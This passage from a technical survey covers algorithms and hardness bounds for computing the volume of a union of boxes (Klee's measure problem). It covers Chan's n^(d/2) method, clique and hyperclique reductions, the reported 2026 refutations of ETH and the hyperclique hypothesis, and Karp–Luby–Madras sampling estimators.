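Plain medians don't guarantee this. A median across axis 1 halves the faces orthogonal to that axis as a whole, but it may leave all those orthogonal to axes 1 and 2 on one side and all those orthogonal to axes 1 and 3 on the other. Chan's solution is to give a face orthogonal to axes i and j the weight

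2^((i + j)/d),

which always lies between 1 and 4. The algorithm considers the faces that meet the cell and are orthogonal to axis 1, and cuts at the weighted median of their x_1-coordinates. It then renumbers the axes, so that axis 1 becomes axis d and every other axis moves down by one. The next cut is again across the new axis 1.

A face that is not orthogonal to the old axis 1 may meet both halves of the cell. Its two axis numbers each fall by one, so its weight falls by a factor of 2^(2/d). For a face orthogonal to the old axis 1 and to axis j, the sum of the axis numbers changes from 1 + j to d + j − 1, which raises its weight by a factor of 2^((d−2)/d). But each half of the cell contains at most half the total weight of these faces, so the net factor is at most 2^((d−2)/d)/2 = 2^(−2/d), the same as for the other faces.

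For three-dimensional boxes, the numbers are as follows.

| Edges orthogonal to axes | Old weight | New weight | Largest share in one half | Net factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 2.52 | 1/2, jointly with the next row | 0.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.52 | 3.17 | 1/2, jointly with the previous row | 0.63 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.17 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.63 |

After three cuts, the total weight in each cell is at most 0.63³ = 1/4 of its original value. In general, every cut reduces the total weight in each half by a factor of at least 2^(2/d), wherever the boxes lie.

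### Adding up the work

Let N be the total weight of the (d − 2)-dimensional faces that meet a cell. After contraction at most N boxes remain, since each has at least one such face and every weight is at least 1. If the algorithm sorts all coordinates once at the start, contraction and cutting take time proportional to N. The total time therefore satisfies

T(N) = 2T(N/2^(2/d)) + O(N).

After m rounds of cutting there are 2^m cells, each with weight at most N/2^(2m/d). Together they require work proportional to

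2^m · N/2^(2m/d) = N · 2^(m(1 − 2/d)).

For d = 2 the work is N in every round. There are about log N rounds, so the total is O(N log N), the same as for Bentley's sweep. For d ≥ 3 the work grows by a constant factor from each round to the next, so the last round dominates. The cells reach constant weight when 2^(2m/d) is about N, and there are then 2^m = N^(d/2) cells. This gives T(N) = O(N^(d/2)). For fixed d each box has a fixed number of faces, so N = O(n) and the bound becomes O(n^(d/2)).

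The algorithm uses memory proportional only to n, because it finishes one half of a cell before starting the other. It therefore stores one chain of cells at a time, and their sizes shrink geometrically. Chan says the method is simple enough to tempt readers to implement it, and supposes that practitioners had already tried similar strategies.

With a small change, the algorithm finds the largest multiplicity of any point. Each slab adds 1 to the multiplicity of the points it covers, so the algorithm records, for every axis, how many deleted slabs cover each coordinate, and looks for the point where the sum of these counts and the number of remaining boxes is largest. This maximum is the number K at which we can stop the inclusion–exclusion formula without error. Finding K this way takes about as long as computing the union's volume directly.

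### Polytopes with slanted sides

Contraction works because the sides of all boxes have the same d directions. When we delete a range of x_1, the sides of a box parallel to axis 1 become shorter and those orthogonal to it only move, so the result is still a box.

Removing a covered range and closing the gap breaks slanted sides that cross the range. Consider the triangle with corners (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3), and suppose that another piece covers the range 1 ≤ x_1 ≤ 2. The slanted side has height 2 at the left end of this range and height 1 at the right end. Closing the gap brings these two points to the same x_1-coordinate, which creates a vertical step of height 1. The uncovered area is still correct, but the triangle is now a non-convex shape that we would have to store as two polytopes. Further contractions can break it into more pieces.

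General polytopes also have no common set of axes to contract along. Within a small cell, many polytopes may look like half-spaces because only one of their sides passes through it. For boxes, these half-spaces fall into d groups, each with parallel boundaries and each a one-dimensional problem, but for general polytopes they may all have different directions. A change of coordinates helps only in special cases. For example, if all the pieces are parallelepipeds whose sides have the same d directions, a linear map turns them into boxes and multiplies every volume by the same factor.

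Without contraction, we can extend every side to a full hyperplane and measure the regions between them, as in the grid method. With m sides in total, there are O(m^d) regions, so the exponent is d instead of d/2. The polytopes of a ReLU network usually have slanted sides, like the pentagon's side along x_1 + x_2 = 3 in the tiny example.

### Cubes and boxes with a common corner

Some families of boxes allow faster algorithms than Chan's general one. An orthant is a region with at most one inequality per axis, such as x_1 ≤ a_1, …, x_d ≤ a_d. Cutting off orthants of this form at a common lower corner gives a set of boxes. The volume of their union is the hypervolume indicator, which researchers use to score sets of solutions to problems with several objectives. With two objectives to maximize and (0,0) as the common corner, the solutions (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) give three rectangles whose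 union is a staircase of area 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Chan's algorithm computes the volume of a union of orthants in n^(d/3) time for d ≥ 4, up to logarithmic factors. It follows the same plan but simplifies more before each cut, handling both slabs and the orthants that restrict only two coordinates inside the cell. For each pair of coordinates, the union of these orthants has staircase-shaped boundaries, which may have many steps.

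The other orthants divide the cell into a grid and cover each grid cell either entirely or not at all. To compute the total, we therefore need only the volume that the staircases leave uncovered in each grid cell, not the shape of the uncovered region. Chan averages over each grid cell and expresses the result through a constant number of new problems with simpler staircases. The size of each new problem is proportional to the number of other orthants.

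An orthant that remains after this step restricts at least three coordinates inside the cell, so only (d − 3)-dimensional faces matter. With the weights 2^((i+j+k)/d), each cut reduces the total by a factor of 2^(3/d), and the exponent falls from d/2 to d/3. The logarithmic factors arise because each simplification replaces one problem with several. Simplifying after every cut would raise the exponent, so the algorithm simplifies only after long runs of cuts.

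The case of unit cubes reduces to that of orthants. In a grid with side length 1, the interior of each unit cube meets at most 2^d cells. Within each of these cells, the cube restricts each coordinate from at most one side, so it looks like an orthant there.

Cubes of different sizes are harder because a small cube can have both of its ends in some direction inside a large cell. But because a cube's sides are equal, a cell that strictly contains both of its ends in direction i must be longer in direction i than in every direction that the cube spans. Cutting the cell across its longest direction therefore reduces the number of such cubes. Bringmann used this property in *Klee's Measure Problem on Fat Boxes in Time O(n^((d+2)/3))* (2010) to obtain the bound in the title. Chan then improved the bound to about n^((d+1)/3) for d ≥ 3.

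The bounds for cubes also apply to fat boxes, whose longest side is at most a constant α times the shortest. Bringmann covers each fat box exactly with at most ⌈α⌉^(d−1) cubes, where ⌈α⌉ is α rounded up. The cubes may overlap, because overlapping regions count only once in the volume of a union. For cubes in three dimensions, Pankaj Agarwal found a nearly linear algorithm in 2010, which is faster than the n^(4/3) that Chan's bound for cubes would give.

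Künnemann's *A tight (non-combinatorial) conditional lower bound for Klee's Measure Problem in 3D* compares the running-time exponents by dimension. In four dimensions, they are 4/3 for unit cubes, 5/3 for cubes of any size and 2 for general boxes.

However, orthants can't be too easy, because the problem for general boxes in d dimensions reduces to the one for orthants in 2d dimensions, with one dimension for each end of an interval. Chan credits this observation to Bringmann. An algorithm for orthants whose running time has an exponent below a quarter of the dimension would therefore beat n^(d/2) for general boxes.

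### A thousand boxes in three and ten dimensions

The following table evaluates these bounds for n = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Bound | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | (2n − 1)^d | 8 × 10^9 | 10^33 |
| Sweep by van Leeuwen and Wood | n^(d−1) | 10^6 | 10^27 |
| Chan, general boxes | n^(d/2) | 3 × 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Cubes | n^((d+1)/3), but about n for d = 3 | 10^3 | 10^11 |
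| Unit cubes and hypervolume indicator | n^(d/3) | 10^3 | 10^10 |

For 1,000 boxes, Chan's bound of O(n^(d/2)) gives about 32,000 steps in three dimensions and 10^15 in ten, ignoring constant factors. At a billion steps per second, 10^15 steps would take more than eleven days, and the constant factors would make the actual time longer. Chan remarks that the constant hidden in O(n^(d/2)) seems to grow only linearly with d. The recurrence alone doesn't establish this, because N starts as the weight of all (d − 2)-dimensional faces, and a ten-dimensional box has 180 of them. Replacing n by 180n multiplies n^5 by about 2 × 10^11. Bringmann cites a sampling method with a bound of dn/ε² steps, which is 10^8 for the same number of boxes in ten dimensions with a relative error of 1%.

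### The exponent since 2013

No algorithm discussed here improves the exponent d/2 for general boxes. For d ≥ 5 and integer coordinates, Chan saves logarithmic factors by using arithmetic on machine words.

Bhore, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dynamic Data Structures for Maximum Depth and Klee's Measure of Boxes*, still give n^(d/2) as the best running time for a fixed set of boxes. Their own data structure maintains the exact volume of the union as boxes are added and removed, taking about n^((d−1)/2) steps per change on average, up to logarithmic factors.

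The two-dimensional version, which several of the same researchers published in 2025 for the largest multiplicity, illustrates the idea. It divides the plane into about √n vertical strips, each containing about √n corners of rectangles. Most rectangles that meet a strip have no corner in it, so they span it from side to side and can be treated as intervals on the vertical axis, which are quick to update. Only rectangles with corners in the strip need more work. A rectangle has corners in at most two strips, so one change takes about √n steps for the strips it spans and another √n for the strips containing its corners.

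A sweep turns a dynamic structure into a static algorithm. Moving a plane through n three-dimensional boxes requires 2n updates to a two-dimensional structure, each taking about √n steps, for a total of about n · √n = n^(3/2) steps. This matches Chan's bound up to logarithmic factors, and a faster dynamic structure in the plane would beat it.

Chan suggested in 2013 that algebraic methods for fast matrix multiplication might reduce the exponent. In 2022, Künnemann gave a reason to doubt this for d = 3, but the argument depended on an assumption about another problem. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) used such algebraic methods to disprove that assumption in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, but they did not give a faster algorithm for boxes. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, includes Klee's measure problem among those for which it is again reasonable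 to hope for faster algorithms.

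## How hard exact computation is

Chan's algorithm takes O(n^(d/2)) steps for n boxes in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Two questions remain about whether an exact algorithm could be faster. The first is whether the running time could be polynomial in both n and d as the dimension grows, and there is strong evidence that it could not. The second is whether the exponent could be smaller than d/2 when the dimension is fixed, say at 3. The strongest evidence against a smaller exponent lost its basis in November 2026.

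### Counting assignments with boxes

A monotone CNF formula is one without NOTs. Setting every variable to true satisfies it, but counting all its satisfying assignments is #P-hard. Bringmann and Friedrich turn this count into the volume of a union of boxes:

1. Negate the formula. An AND of n clauses becomes an OR of n ANDs, one for each way of violating a clause. With d variables, the formula and its negation together account for all 2^d assignments.
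2. Turn each clause into a box with its lowest corner at the origin. Along axis i, the box has side 1 if x_i occurs in the clause and side 2 if it doesn't.
3. As in the earlier DNF example, read each unit cube as the assignment (x_1, …, x_d) at its lowest corner. The cube lies in a clause's box exactly when all the variables of that clause are 0, which is when the assignment violates the clause.

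The volume U of the union is therefore the number of assignments that violate at least one clause, and the other 2^d − U assignments satisfy the formula.

The formula (x_1 OR x_2) AND x_3, for example, gives the boxes [0,1]×[0,1]×[0,2], of volume 2, and [0,2]×[0,2]×[0,1], of volume 4. They share the unit cube at the origin, so their union has volume 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The formula therefore has 8 − 5 = 3 satisfying assignments, namely (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1).

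An algorithm that computed the volume of a union of n d-dimensional boxes in time polynomial in n and d could also count the satisfying assignments of any monotone CNF formula in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP. The problem is this hard even when all the boxes share a corner and no side is more than twice as long as another. Bringmann and Friedrich point out that computing the hypervolume indicator exactly is therefore also #P-hard.

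It is easy to decide whether these boxes fill the whole cube [0,2]^d, because the unit cube farthest from the origin is covered only if one box is the whole cube. This question also becomes hard when the formula contains NOTs. If a clause contains NOT x_i, its box gets the interval [1,2] on axis i, and the uncovered unit cubes again correspond to the satisfying assignments. Deciding whether any point stays uncovered is then as hard as deciding whether a CNF formula is satisfiable.

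The proof applies only to exact volumes. With 40 variables, U can be close to 2^40, or about 10^12, so a 1% error in U would be about 10^10, far larger than a count of a few thousand satisfying assignments. A good relative approximation of U may therefore still be easy to find.

The construction also doesn't show that the problem is hard in a fixed dimension. In three dimensions it can produce at most eight different boxes, however many clauses the formula has. Lower bounds for fixed d need boxes with many different coordinates.

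### Cliques as uncovered cells

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. Chan reduced the search for a clique of d vertices to a problem about boxes in d dimensions, and Künnemann explains the case d = 3 in detail.

Number the m vertices of the graph from 0 to m − 1 and divide the cube [0,m]^d into unit cells. The cell with lowest corner (v_1, …, v_d) represents the choice of these d vertices. For every two axes i and j and every two vertices u and v without an edge between them (including u = v), add a box that covers all cells with v_i = u and v_j = v. This box has side 1 along axes i and j and side m along the others. A cell then stays uncovered exactly when its vertices form a clique. Each clique appears in d! orders, so

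m^d − U = d! × (the number of d-cliques).

For example, consider a graph with vertices 0, 1, 2 and 3 and edges 0–1, 0–2, 1–2 and 2–3. Of the 16 ordered pairs of vertices, 8 have no edge, so the three pairs of axes give 24 boxes. The graph's only triangle leaves 6 of the 64 cells uncovered, so the union has volume 58.

For fixed d, the reduction turns a graph with m vertices into O(m²) boxes. An algorithm that measures the union of n boxes in n^(d/2 − ε) steps would therefore find d-cliques in about m^(d − 2ε) steps, whereas trying every set of d vertices takes about m^d.

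Matrix multiplication is faster than this exhaustive search. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal entries of A³ add up to six times the number of triangles. The schoolbook method multiplies two m × m matrices in about m³ steps, but Strassen found in 1969 how to use additions and subtractions to reduce this to m^2.81. The best possible exponent is called ω. An OpenAI preprint from October 2026 gives an upper bound of 9/4 on ω. The same approach finds d-cliques in about m^(ωd/3) steps when d is divisible by 3.

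Chan therefore claimed the limit n^(d/2) only for "combinatorial" algorithms, which avoid such algebraic shortcuts. Künnemann objects that this class has no generally accepted definition and that fast matrix multiplication is a reasonable way to look for a better algorithm. For algorithms of any kind, the reduction gives a lower bound of about n^(ωd/6), assuming the current approach to cliques is optimal. In three dimensions this is n^1.125 if ω = 9/4, but only n, the time needed to read the input, if ω = 2.

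### How the exponent depends on the dimension

The clique reduction also shows that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d. Under the assumption FPT ≠ W[1], as Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, puts it, no algorithm can find a clique of k vertices in a graph with m vertices in F(k)·m^c steps, where F is a computable function and c is a constant independent of k. The reduction turns cliques of d vertices into boxes in d dimensions, so the assumption also rules out F(d)·n^c steps for boxes, and the exponent of n must grow with d.

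W[1]-hardness doesn't determine how fast the exponent of n must grow with d. An exponent of √d, for example, would be consistent with it. Bringmann and Friedrich therefore overstate the result when they write that FPT ≠ W[1] rules out every running time n^(o(d)), where o(d) means an exponent that grows more slowly than d. *Bringing Order to Special Cases of Klee's Measure Problem* (2013) derives the same bound from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

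ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a CNF formula with at most three variables per clause is satisfiable. Trying every assignment to N variables takes about 2^N steps. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cN) steps times a polynomial in the length of the formula. Even under this assumption, the bound for boxes implies only that the exponent is at least proportional to d, and it doesn't determine whether the constant of proportionality is 1/2.

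### Triples instead of pairs

To get a tight bound for algorithms of any kind, Künnemann replaced graphs with 3-uniform hypergraphs, whose edges contain three vertices each. A hyperclique is a set of vertices in which every three vertices form an edge. The 3-uniform hyperclique hypothesis states that finding a hyperclique of k vertices in a hypergraph with m vertices takes m^(k − o(1)) steps for every fixed k ≥ 4, which would make exhaustive search essentially optimal.

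The obvious adaptation of Chan's reduction uses one box for every triple that is not an edge, so it needs up to about m³ boxes and gives only the exponent d/3, which is 1 in three dimensions. Künnemann improved it by encoding four vertices in three coordinates. If ten vertices are numbered from 0 to 9, the i-th coordinate is a two-digit number with first digit v_i and second digit v_4. Vertices 3, 5, 8 and 7, for example, give the cell (37, 57, 87).

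Numbers with the same first digit form an interval, so if the vertices 3, 5 and 8 don't form an edge, the single box [30,40]×[50,60]×[80,90] excludes them for every v_4. If 3, 5 and 7 don't form an edge, the box [37,38]×[50,60]×[0,100] excludes them for every v_3. Other boxes cover the cells in which the second digits differ. For example, when the first coordinate is 37 and v_2 = 5, the intervals [50,57] and [58,60] cover every second coordinate except 57. Each box depends on only three vertices, so O(m³) boxes encode a search over m⁴ choices, and the exponent rises to 4/3.

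For the tight bound, Künnemann splits 3g vertices into three groups of g. Each coordinate has 2g digits, which list one group in order and then the next group in reverse. With g = 2, the coordinates are

a_1 a_2 b_2 b_1, b_1 b_2 c_2 c_1 and c_1 c_2 a_2 a_1.

A box can fix the leading digits of a coordinate and leave the rest free. To exclude the triple a_2, b_2, c_2, a box fixes the first three digits of the first coordinate and the first two of the third, five digits in all. In general, fixing at most 2g + 1 digits is enough for every triple and every consistency check, so O(m^(2g+1)) boxes encode the search. The resulting exponent, 3g/(2g + 1), is 1.2 for g = 2, about 1.43 for g = 10 and about 1.49 for g = 100, and it approaches 3/2 as g grows. Under the hyperclique hypothesis, therefore, no algorithm for three-dimensional boxes can run in n^(3/2 − ε) steps for any ε > 0.

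In *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques*, Gorbachev and Künnemann (2023) found similar orderings in higher dimensions, partly by computer search. Their four-dimensional ordering encodes 40 vertices with O(m^21) boxes, and their five-dimensional ordering does so with O(m^18), which gives exponents of 40/21 (about 1.90) and 40/18 (about 2.22). They also proved that no ordering of this kind gives the exponent 2 in four dimensions, and that for large d the method can't give an exponent above d/3 + O(√d).

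The table compares the exponents. The columns for graph cliques assume that matrix multiplication gives the best possible clique algorithm.

| Dimension | Chan's algorithm | Lower bound from hypercliques | From graph cliques, ω = 9/4 | From graph cliques, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.22 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.57 | 2.25 | 2 |
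| 8 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 3.33 |

### The refutations of 2026

The hyperclique hypothesis is false. In a preprint of November 2026, Fischer gives an algorithm that finds and counts hypercliques of four vertices in O(m^3.99999) steps, with a similar improvement for larger hypercliques and for edges with more vertices. The counting matters here because a volume computation returns the number of hypercliques, so Künnemann's bound would still hold if finding hypercliques had become easier but counting them had not.

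The number of hypercliques of four vertices is, up to a constant factor, the sum of

A_xyz · B_xyw · C_xzw · D_yzw

over all x, y, z and w, where each factor is 1 if its three vertices form an edge and 0 otherwise. Earlier results had shown that two standard algebraic methods need about m⁴ steps for this sum, including one that combines the factors in a single fixed order, such as A with B and C with D. Fischer's algorithm uses different orders for different parts of the sum. It splits the sum by repeatedly applying a general form of the identity

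u_12·v_12 + u_21·v_21 = u_12·v_21 + u_21·v_12 + (u_12 − u_21)(v_12 − v_21),

which we can check by multiplying out the last product. Some parts are cheaper to compute by combining A with B first, others by combining B with C. Taking the cheaper order for each part and using Strassen's matrix multiplication brings the total below m⁴.

The saving in this version is tiny because the exponent in the proof is about 3.99998. The saving is a factor of m^0.00002, which reaches two only at 2^50,000 vertices. Fischer did not try to optimize the exponent and reports that newer bounds on matrix multiplication lower it to 3.9583.

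Fischer obtained the results in a long chat with ChatGPT and refined them with Claude, with minimal human input, and takes full responsibility for the contents. Chan and colleagues give two other proofs for 3-uniform hypergraphs, which they also obtained with ChatGPT but rewrote and checked themselves. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a further refutation that ChatGPT found, which also covers counting. All of these are recent preprints, but the hypothesis would still be refuted if one of the proofs contained a mistake.

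A few weeks earlier, at the end of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic challenged ETH in separate papers, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with algorithms that their AI systems had found. Fischer notes that Anthropic's proof already contains the identity above and also splits a count into signed parts, with an order of evaluation chosen for each.

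*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(N log log N/√log N)). It estimates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Such an algorithm still refutes ETH, because ETH concerns the limit of large N.

The independent check of these papers was still under way when the first reports appeared. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof confirms a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are helping to organize an independent review with Ryan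 Williams, a longtime sceptic of the hypothesis (AFP interview with all three in The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) already treat ETH as false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, while Molter includes the condition "if the reported bounds hold".

The case against the hyperclique hypothesis doesn't depend on this review. Alman and colleagues explain that the new 3-SAT algorithms don't by themselves give a faster search for hypercliques, so the two refutations are separate results.

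### Which bounds still stand

| Bound for the exact volume of n boxes | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At least about n log n steps | None | Stands |
| No running time polynomial in n and d | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No running time F(d)·n^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| No running time n^(o(d)) | ETH | No basis if the 3-SAT algorithms are correct |
| No combinatorial algorithm with exponent below d/2 | No combinatorial clique search beats exhaustive search by a power of m | Stands |
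| No exponent below ωd/6 | No clique search beats matrix multiplication | Stands |
| No exponent below 1.5, 1.90 and 2.22 for d = 3, 4 and 5 | Hyperclique hypothesis | No basis |

The #P-hardness proof does not depend on any hypothesis, and the new 3-SAT algorithms still take more than polynomial time. Molter notes that both algorithms count satisfying assignments, so in the special case where every clause has at most three variables, they can compute the volume of Bringmann and Friedrich's boxes in 2^(o(d)) steps, times a polynomial in n.

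Such savings would still be limited for general boxes under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues propose as a fallback. They prove it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(N^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The construction with NOTs turns N variables into N dimensions, so the hypothesis also rules out computing the volume of a union of boxes in 2^(d^(1−ε)) steps, times a polynomial in n.

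The failure of ETH removes some indirect support for W[1]-hardness, because ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but it isn't known to imply FPT = W[1]. We can try to find a clique of k vertices in a graph with m vertices by writing each clique vertex in binary and running a 3-SAT algorithm. This encoding takes about k·log m variables, and ruling out two non-adjacent vertices takes a clause with about 2·log m variables. Splitting each long clause into clauses of three adds new variables, and there can be about m² long clauses for every two positions in the clique, so the new algorithms save too little.

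Another assumption could restore the lower bound that rules out n^(o(d)) steps. Molter describes the k × k Clique Hypothesis, under which no algorithm can decide in 2^(o(k log k)) steps whether a graph whose vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns has a clique with one vertex from each row. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can find ordinary cliques in F(k)·m^(o(k)) steps, and therefore none can compute the volume of a union of boxes in n^(o(d)) steps. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to refute the hypothesis.

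The loss of the hyperclique bounds also weakens Künnemann's result that general boxes are harder than cubes in every dimension d ≥ 3. That result relied on a lower bound for boxes that was always above (d + 1)/3, the exponent of the algorithm for cubes. With ω = 9/4, the bound from graph cliques is 3d/8, which exceeds the exponent for cubes only for d ≥ 9 and for d = 3, where cubes have a nearly linear algorithm. In four to eight dimensions, no bound in the table now rules out an algorithm for general boxes as fast as the one for cubes.

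### Why boxes did not become easier

Künnemann's reduction turns a hypergraph into a set of boxes, so a fast algorithm for boxes would find hypercliques quickly. A faster algorithm for hypercliques doesn't give a faster algorithm for boxes, because we would first have to turn an arbitrary set of boxes into a hypergraph, and the reduction doesn't do this.

Max-3-SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. A known reduction turns its formulas into hypergraphs, which gives Chan and colleagues an algorithm for Max-3-SAT that takes O(2^(0.99N)) steps, but they give no such result for boxes.

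The reduction still gives a weaker lower bound if finding hypercliques is hard enough. If finding a hyperclique of k vertices takes m^(ck) steps for some constant c and all large k, then computing the volume of a union of n three-dimensional boxes takes about n^(3c/2) steps. The hyperclique hypothesis corresponds to c = 1. The algorithm by Chan and colleagues takes O(m^3.957) steps for k = 4, so c is at most 0.99. If nobody could improve on it, the exponent for boxes would still be at least 1.48. But there is no comparable reason to believe that this algorithm is optimal, and Fischer expects much larger improvements.

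Such improvements can't make c arbitrarily small unless finding cliques in graphs also becomes easier. The triangles of a graph form a 3-uniform hypergraph with the same cliques of three or more vertices, so an algorithm that finds hypercliques also finds ordinary cliques. If today's clique algorithms are optimal and ω = 9/4, then c is at least 3/4 and the exponent for three-dimensional boxes is at least 1.125, the same bound that Chan's reduction gives.

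## Estimating a union by sampling its pieces

Random sampling can estimate U to within a few percent without measuring any intersections, and the computation required does not grow exponentially with the dimension. For 1,000 boxes in any dimension, an algorithm that Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras published in 1989 has at least a 3/4 chance of getting within 1% of the volume after about 1.7 × 10^8 membership tests.

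### Random points in a surrounding domain

The simplest sampling method draws N uniform points from a domain that contains the union and multiplies the share of hits by the domain's volume. If the union fills a share μ of the domain, each point hits it with probability μ. The share of hits then has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Its standard error, meaning its standard deviation, is a fraction √((1 − μ)/(μN)) of μ. To reduce this fraction to ε, we need

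N = (1 − μ)/(με²)

points, which is about 1/(με²) when μ is small. For μ = 10^−6 and ε = 0.01, that is 10^10 points, of which only about 10,000 hit the union.

The three rectangles fill 17% of the square [0,10]×[0,10], so a relative standard error of 5% requires 1,953 points. For the box of side 1/2 in the 50-dimensional unit cube, the first hit takes about 10^15 points on average. The method works well for additive approximation, because the standard error is at most 1/(2√N) of the domain's volume, whatever μ is.

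Sampling from the smallest box that contains the union can still produce very few hits. Two unit squares in opposite corners of a square with side 1,000 fill only two millionths of it, and no smaller box contains both. Analyzing the hits and misses more cleverly can't help much, because estimating a mean μ requires at least on the order of 1/(με²) samples, by a general lower bound that Bringmann and colleagues cite.

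### Choosing a piece before the point

Karp and Luby avoided this problem in *Monte-Carlo algorithms for enumeration and reliability problems* (1983) by drawing points only from the pieces. Their method chooses piece i with probability V_i/S_1, where S_1 is the sum of the volumes V_i, as in inclusion–exclusion. It then draws a uniform point x from that piece.

Piece i contributes density (V_i/S_1) · (1/V_i) = 1/S_1 at each of its points. These contributions add, so a point x that lies in k(x) pieces has density k(x)/S_1. For the three rectangles, the sampled point lies in exactly 1, 2 or 3 of them with probability 11/24, 10/24 or 3/24, respectively.

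Points with high multiplicity therefore turn up too often, and an estimator has to correct for this. Since we know S_1, it is enough to estimate the ratio

ρ = U/S_1,

which is 17/24 for the rectangles. This is the reciprocal of the average multiplicity, so it is never below 1/n. The share μ, by contrast, has no such lower limit.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains the method through pairs (x, i), where x is a point of piece i. To picture the pairs, imagine moving the pieces apart until they no longer overlap. The separated pieces have total volume S_1, and a point with multiplicity k appears in k of them. If we mark exactly one copy of each point, the marked copies have total volume U. Sampling the pairs uniformly is the same as choosing points uniformly from a region of volume S_1, and the marked part always fills at least 1/n of that region.

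### Three estimators of the same ratio

The first-piece indicator marks the copy in the piece with the lowest number. It equals 1 if no piece with a lower number than i contains x, and 0 otherwise. Every pair has the same density 1/S_1, so once we know x, each of the k(x) pieces that contain it is equally likely to be the chosen one. The indicator therefore equals 1 with probability 1/k(x), and its mean is

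∫ (1/k(x)) · (k(x)/S_1) dx = U/S_1,

where the integral runs over the union.

A second estimator is 1/k(x), which has the same mean by the same integral. *An introduction to randomized algorithms* (Karp, 1991) presents this version, multiplied by S_1. Using 1/k(x) removes the randomness due to the choice of piece at a given point, so the variance is never larger than the indicator's. However, we must test x against every other piece.

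For the third estimator, from the 1989 algorithm, we pick pieces uniformly at random, with repetition, until one contains x. Each test succeeds with probability k(x)/n, so the number of tests t has mean n/k(x) for a given x. Hence t/n has mean 1/k(x) for that x and mean U/S_1 overall.

We compare the estimators by their relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. An average of N independent samples has a relative standard error of √(relative variance/N).

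- The indicator takes only the values 0 and 1, so its relative variance is (1 − ρ)/ρ = 7/17, or about 0.41.
- The mean of 1/k² is (11 + 5/2 + 1/3)/24, or about 0.576. Subtracting ρ² = 0.502 leaves a variance of 0.075, so the relative variance is about 0.15.
- At a given x, the mean of (t/n)² is 2/k² − 1/(nk). Averaging this over x gives 22/24, so the relative variance is about 0.83.

| Estimator | Relative variance | Points for a 5% standard error | Average tests per point | Tests in total |
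|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-piece indicator | 0.41 | 165 | 0.92 | 151 |
| 1/k(x) | 0.15 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Waiting time t/n | 0.83 | 331 | 2.13 | 703 |

The indicator needs less than one test per point on average, because a point drawn from A needs no test and we can stop testing a point drawn from C if A contains it.

The waiting time is the worst of the three estimators here. It adds its own noise, and with only three pieces, not testing them all saves little work. Even when the pieces are disjoint, it has a relative variance of 1 − 1/n, whereas the other two estimators always equal 1 and give S_1 exactly. The polytopes in a network's violating set don't overlap, so none of these corrections helps there.

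### Where the waiting time saves a factor n

Suppose that 1,000 pieces share a core of volume 1, and that each also contains a region of volume 0.001 that no other piece covers. The union has volume 2, half of it outside the core, while the volumes of the pieces sum to S_1 = 1,001. On average, only one sampled point in 1,001 lands outside the core, so the method needs many points to measure that half of the union.

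The relative variance of 1/k(x) is 249.5, the largest value possible with 1,000 pieces. Reaching a standard error of 5% takes 99,800 points with 999 tests each, or about 10^8 tests. Nearly all of this work is wasted, because any point in the core lies in the first piece tested.

The waiting-time estimator stops testing once it finds a piece that contains the point. This takes one test in the core and about 1,000 outside it, an average of two per point. Its relative variance is 499.5, so it needs twice as many points, but the total number of tests falls by a factor of 250, to about 400,000.

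In general, a sample of t/n takes nρ tests on average, and we need at most on the order of 1/(ρε²) points, so the average total is at most of order n/ε² tests, whatever ρ is. If we instead compute k(x) in full, every point takes about n tests, and the total is of order n²/ε² in the worst case.

The first-piece indicator can make this saving too, if we put the pieces in random order once at the start and test them in that order until one contains x. The indicator is 1 if this is the chosen piece and 0 otherwise. If k of the n pieces contain x, we test (n + 1)/(k + 1) pieces on average, which is at most n/k. An unlucky fixed order can require many more tests. For example, if the first 500 of 1,000 pieces are tiny and lie far from the rest, almost every point needs 500 useless tests.

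### The self-adjusting algorithm

Karp, Luby and Madras turned the waiting time into an algorithm that decides for itself how many points to draw. They described it in *Monte-Carlo approximation algorithms for enumeration problems* (1989) for finite sets, and Bringmann and Friedrich adapted it to volumes. With exact queries, it works as follows:

1. Compute all V_i and their sum S_1, and set T = 8 ln(8)(1 + ε)n/ε².
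2. Choose piece i with probability V_i/S_1 and a uniform point x in it.
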